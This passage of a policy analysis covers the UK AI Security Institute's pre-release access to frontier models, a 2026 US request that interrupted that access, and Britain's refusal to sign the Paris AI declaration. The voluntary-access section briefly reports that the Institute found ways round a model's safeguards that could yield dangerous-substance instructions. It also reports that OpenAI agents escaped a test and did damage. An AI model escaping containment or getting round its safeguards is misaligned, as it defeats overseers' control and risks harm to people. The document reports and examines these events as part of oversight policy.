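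*Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported a concern about whether the Institute can remain objective when it tests a partner's models. According to DSIT's press release (2025), the Google DeepMind memorandum involves no financial commitments, so the company isn't paying the Institute. But the government wants these companies' investment and their help with public services, and it relies on their goodwill for access, so it has several reasons to avoid a public quarrel over a bad test result.

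### Whether voluntary access held up

The leading companies cooperated with the Institute for most of its first three years. In May 2026 Narayan told MPs that the Institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including on Anthropic's Mythos. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that the Institute had been among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model with more safeguards.

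One peer drew the opposite conclusion from the same tests. The peer said the Institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer wanted the Institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute this account, and replied that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

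The peer's account is less damning than it sounds, because Kyle had said in Munich that every model the Institute had tested was vulnerable to such attacks. A ban on releasing any model with a known weakness would therefore have stopped every release. Neither speaker addressed the more important questions of how serious these weaknesses were and whether Anthropic had reduced them before the launch. The case does show that Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model, even after the Institute had found a problem.

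Britain had tested both models in advance and could give advice about them, but the United States government could force Anthropic to withdraw them. Another peer said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to make them unavailable to everyone except US citizens, and the minister said that they were now unavailable worldwide. A third peer understood that the reason was security flaws, though it is unclear whether these were the ones the Institute had found.

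OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, which exposed a different weakness. They did their damage during the test, so an examination shortly before release could have come too late to prevent it. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and how confident the government was that developers' own safety evaluations were "sufficiently robust". These are good questions because the system is voluntary, and the government mostly learns about a company's internal tests from the company itself.

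Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had advised the Prime Minister on AI. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Her concern was about that agency and its money, not the Institute's tests, but it is another example of how close the government had become to the companies it was examining.

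Five days after the letter, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left the Institute out of pre-release testing. The company had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

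The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that American officials wanted to secure their own systems first. One of them said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

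The companies had launched those three models on 22 September, so the Institute could presumably still examine them as a customer, but it had lost the chance to find problems before their release. Its position was worse with Mythos 5.1, which no British organisation could use.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the Institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from the first newspaper report to the second. For Anthropic, the interruption had begun at least 15 days before the first report, with Mythos 5.1.

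The interruption is serious evidence against relying on voluntary access, but it doesn't show that the companies no longer wanted to work with the Institute. They withheld models at the request of the US government, which later lifted the restriction. A British law compelling access would not necessarily have got the Institute the model, because Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House. In July 2025 Clark said the British government expected companies to keep their promises, but by the autumn of 2026 the Institute's access also depended on whether the US government would let them.

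## Other countries and the refusal to sign the Paris declaration

The White House did not break any published promise to Britain when it interrupted the Institute's early access to American models in 2026. The two governments had agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, while Sunak was prime minister, but it dealt with cooperation between their testing institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) says the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, work together on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information within the limits of national law and their contracts. Their most specific plan was to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

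On 21 November 2024 both institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco with eight other founding members, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set out plans to advance research on the risks of advanced AI, agree on good practice in testing, find common ways of interpreting test results, and share information and tools with countries at every level of development. It qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member could decide what to withhold.

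Britain was also preparing for the Paris summit of February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In October 2024 an MP asked what subjects the participants had proposed. Clark replied on the 14th that France had planned five tracks: trust in AI, global governance, innovation, public interest and the future of work. Britain belonged to the working group for each track, so it had about four months to press its views on global governance. It later found the declaration unclear on that subject.

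### What the declaration contained

The Paris declaration is six paragraphs long and bound nobody. The website of the Prime Minister of Canada carries the English text, in which the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encouraging innovation while avoiding the concentration of markets
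- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- coordinating international governance

The signatories also described a platform that nine countries had founded to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use that the International Energy Agency would host, and a network of observatories that would study AI's effects on jobs. On governance, they called for dialogue and "global reflection", and reaffirmed support for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", but made no new commitment on dangerous models.

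The official list has 60 signatories, made up of 58 states (including the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. The same list appears on the Canadian site and in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Press reports varied from 57 countries to 61, partly because journalists treated the Vatican and the two unions differently. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) gave 57 countries plus those three, which also makes 60. The figure of 61 countries in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* is too high even with both unions included.

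Another version from the French presidency, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), may have added to the confusion. It has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Britain and the United States are on neither list.

### The government's explanations

Clark commented on 11 February, the day of the refusal, though it is unclear where. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) published her remark that evening in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. The next day she spoke at the opening of the London AI Hub, a shared workspace for start-ups. According to UKTN's *'We'll follow that quickly'*, she said British negotiators had "worked till the eleventh hour" to change the text, but did not explain what they had wanted to change.

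Clark also discussed investment at the hub. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had announced €109 billion of AI investment during the summit, and Clark said "we'll be following that very quickly". She announced nothing specific but pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which she called the Prime Minister's top priority. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) records a minister saying the same day that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had brought in £30 billion for digital and AI infrastructure since taking office. That is about a third of the French figure, although the two totals may not count the same things.

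Other members of the government were more specific about the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports a spokesperson's reasons, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) has a fuller account from Downing Street. Kyle, who had represented Britain in Paris, answered a question from Onwurah in the Commons on 12 February (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Lord Vallance and Clark later gave written answers. Baroness Twycross, the gambling and heritage minister, wrote to a peer who had raised the matter in the Lords (Twycross, 2025).

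| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Explanation | Reason named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Clark | There were areas "that we didn't quite agree with" | None |
| 11 February | Government spokesperson | Not "enough practical clarity on global governance", and too little on national security | Governance and national security |
| 11 February | Downing Street spokesman | It "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" | Opportunity and security, as well as the two reasons above |
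| 12 February | Clark | "we couldn't agree on the fine language and the changes we wanted" | None |
| 12 February | Kyle | National security "prevented us from signing the overall agreement" | National security |
| 26 February | Vallance | The spokesperson's explanation, almost word for word | Governance and national security |
| 7 March | Clark | "not able to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration" | None directly, but she mentioned balancing "opportunity with security" |
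| 24 July | Twycross | The spokesperson's explanation again | Governance and national security |

The three vaguest explanations are all Clark's, though this probably doesn't mean she disagreed with her colleagues. Her written answer shares several phrases with Vallance's from nine days earlier, including a promise that Britain would be "an active and eager participant" in future summits. But she expressed regret at the failure to agree instead of repeating his criticism of the declaration. She was answering an MP who had asked about damage to Britain's reputation abroad, so she had an obvious diplomatic reason not to criticise a text that France had sponsored. She did not assess the damage, and listed the international bodies in which Britain remained active.

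The government still held to its original reasons in July, when Twycross repeated them. She also renewed the promise of AI legislation, which Clark had left out of her answer about powers for the Institute six days earlier, but added that the legislation must fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

The two reasons suggest different objections to the declaration. A government worried about national security would normally want it to cover AI's dangers more fully, while one worried about "opportunity" might well want less about them, which was closer to the American position in Paris. Downing Street gave both reasons, but Kyle mentioned only national security, even though Onwurah had also asked him about governance.

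### The missing passage

No minister appears to have publicly identified the wording Britain could not accept. Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). If he did, the letter does not seem to be public.

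The government objected mainly to what the declaration left out, although Kramer's question implied that it contained something objectionable. The wording that British negotiators proposed would therefore be the most useful evidence, but the government does not appear to have published it.

A late draft gives a partial view of the negotiations. EU officials circulated it on 7 February, four days before the refusal, as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It differs from the final text in only one sentence of substance. In the draft, the signatories had worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final version they only took note of discussions in international forums. It is not known who asked for this change. If Britain wanted more practical clarity on governance,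 the change moved the text slightly further from its position, so its later complaint would look odd if Britain had requested the change itself.

The complaint is a fair description of the declaration. The word "security" does not appear in the English text, and the paragraph on governance sets no deadlines or duties. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, which may explain why it does not discuss defence. But signatories could still have discussed criminals or terrorists misusing civilian models.

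Some people who wanted stronger action on AI safety also thought the declaration was weak. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was in Paris, called its promise of an open and inclusive process "completely meaningless" as a way of achieving safety (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, told Computer Weekly that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits and had no tools for holding companies to account.

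### What Britain signed instead

Kyle told MPs that Britain had signed or joined four other initiatives that week: a coalition for sustainable AI, the network of observatories on work, a statement with France on cybersecurity, and a statement on AI and gender linked to an international partnership against online harassment. In March, Clark mentioned agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce, but not the one on gender.

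The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain among ten governments supporting the coalition, along with France, Germany and Kenya. The coalition's 91 partners planned to work together to reduce AI's environmental impact, including its use of electricity and water.

Through these agreements, Britain backed work on sustainability and jobs, two of the subjects the declaration covered most concretely, so it is unlikely to have objected to the declaration's main themes. Governance and safety are likelier points of dispute, which is consistent with what the spokesperson and Vallance said.

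The trade body UKAI nevertheless supported the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, agreed that environmental responsibility mattered but questioned how to balance it with the industry's growing need for energy. He also welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners. Neither reason matched the government's account, since Britain had just joined the sustainability coalition and Downing Street denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States.

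Dudfield, of Full Fact, thought Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also urged ministers to stop leaving decisions about misleading AI-generated content to technology companies. Signing would have done little to change that, because the declaration contained only a general promise on information integrity. The argument about credibility is stronger, since Britain had started the summit series but did not sign the main agreement at the third.

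Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the declaration mattered less than the institutions and money that came out of the Paris summit. He pointed to the sustainability coalition and the new public interest foundation, Current AI. On this view, Britain's side agreements mattered more than its refusal to sign, provided it put work into them.

### Whether Britain was following the United States

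The United States also refused to sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and American officials reportedly disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether Britain objected to anything in the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

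The government repeatedly denied this. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said. Alex Norris, a communities minister, told Sky News that siding with Washington was "not how we make decisions". Starmer's spokesperson went further, saying they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. That is hard to take literally, because British officials had been negotiating the same text until the last moment and Vance had just set out the American view in public.

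Academics and analysts disagreed about Britain's motive for refusing to sign. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas saw both "a strategic alignment with the US" and an older British preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gave a nearly opposite reading, in which the refusal, combined with Britain's continued spending on the Institute, could be a sign of "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy".

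Clark's second written answer of 7 March gives some support to Tasioulas's point about regulation. An MP had asked whether DSIT had assessed the merits of copying the EU's AI Act, a broad law whose duties vary with the risk of each use. Clark did not say whether it had. She repeated the government's line on targeted legislation and existing regulators, but she also called the EU "a key science and technology partner" and mentioned regular exchanges on regulation. She was politer about European rules than Vance had been, but did not commit Britain to any of them.

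Britain did not adopt the whole American position. It signed the statement on gender and joined the sustainability coalition, whose listed supporters did not include the United States government. According to the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*, Britain had also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The declaration's references to human rights are therefore unlikely to be why Britain refused to sign it.

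The government's criticisms of the text were accurate, but they don't fully explain the decision. Governments often sign vague declarations, and this one had no legal force. Australia, Canada, Japan and Ukraine all signed despite having serious security concerns. The American refusal made it easier for Britain to refuse and more awkward to sign, so relations with Washington probably influenced the decision, but no public document or first-hand account shows that they determined it.

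### After Paris

Britain kept its place among the countries that test AI after refusing to sign the declaration. In December 2025 the network founded in San Francisco became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The change removed "safety" from the network's name, ten months after the Institute made the same change to its own. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members, including France and the United States. Narayan said coordinating the network would help Britain "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI".

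Britain was coordinator but did not dominate the work. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the change. Its parent agency, NIST, wrote that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's own efforts.

Britain then signed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Britain, the United States and China among the declaration's supporters. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, its principles are voluntary and its seven themes range from wider access to AI resources to "secure and trusted AI".

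Britain's support for the New Delhi declaration is further evidence that vagueness alone does not explain its refusal to sign in Paris, because the New Delhi declaration covered similar ground and was also non-binding. One important difference was that the United States supported it. Although two summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the theme of security may have met part of Britain's earlier complaint, Britain made the same choice as the United States both times.

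UK AISI's 2026 account of its international work, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, is mainly about methods. It reports that the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for independent testers. The guidance, which builds partly on a NIST publication, covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities, and keeping proper records. The Canadian institute separately argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. The Network's members planned to look at AI agents next.

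Such guidance helps testers who already have access to a model. In November 2026 Burnham proposed an international agreement on independent checks, which would go further than either the 2024 memorandum or the Network's mission statement. Neither of those gave the Institute a right to examine an American model before its release.
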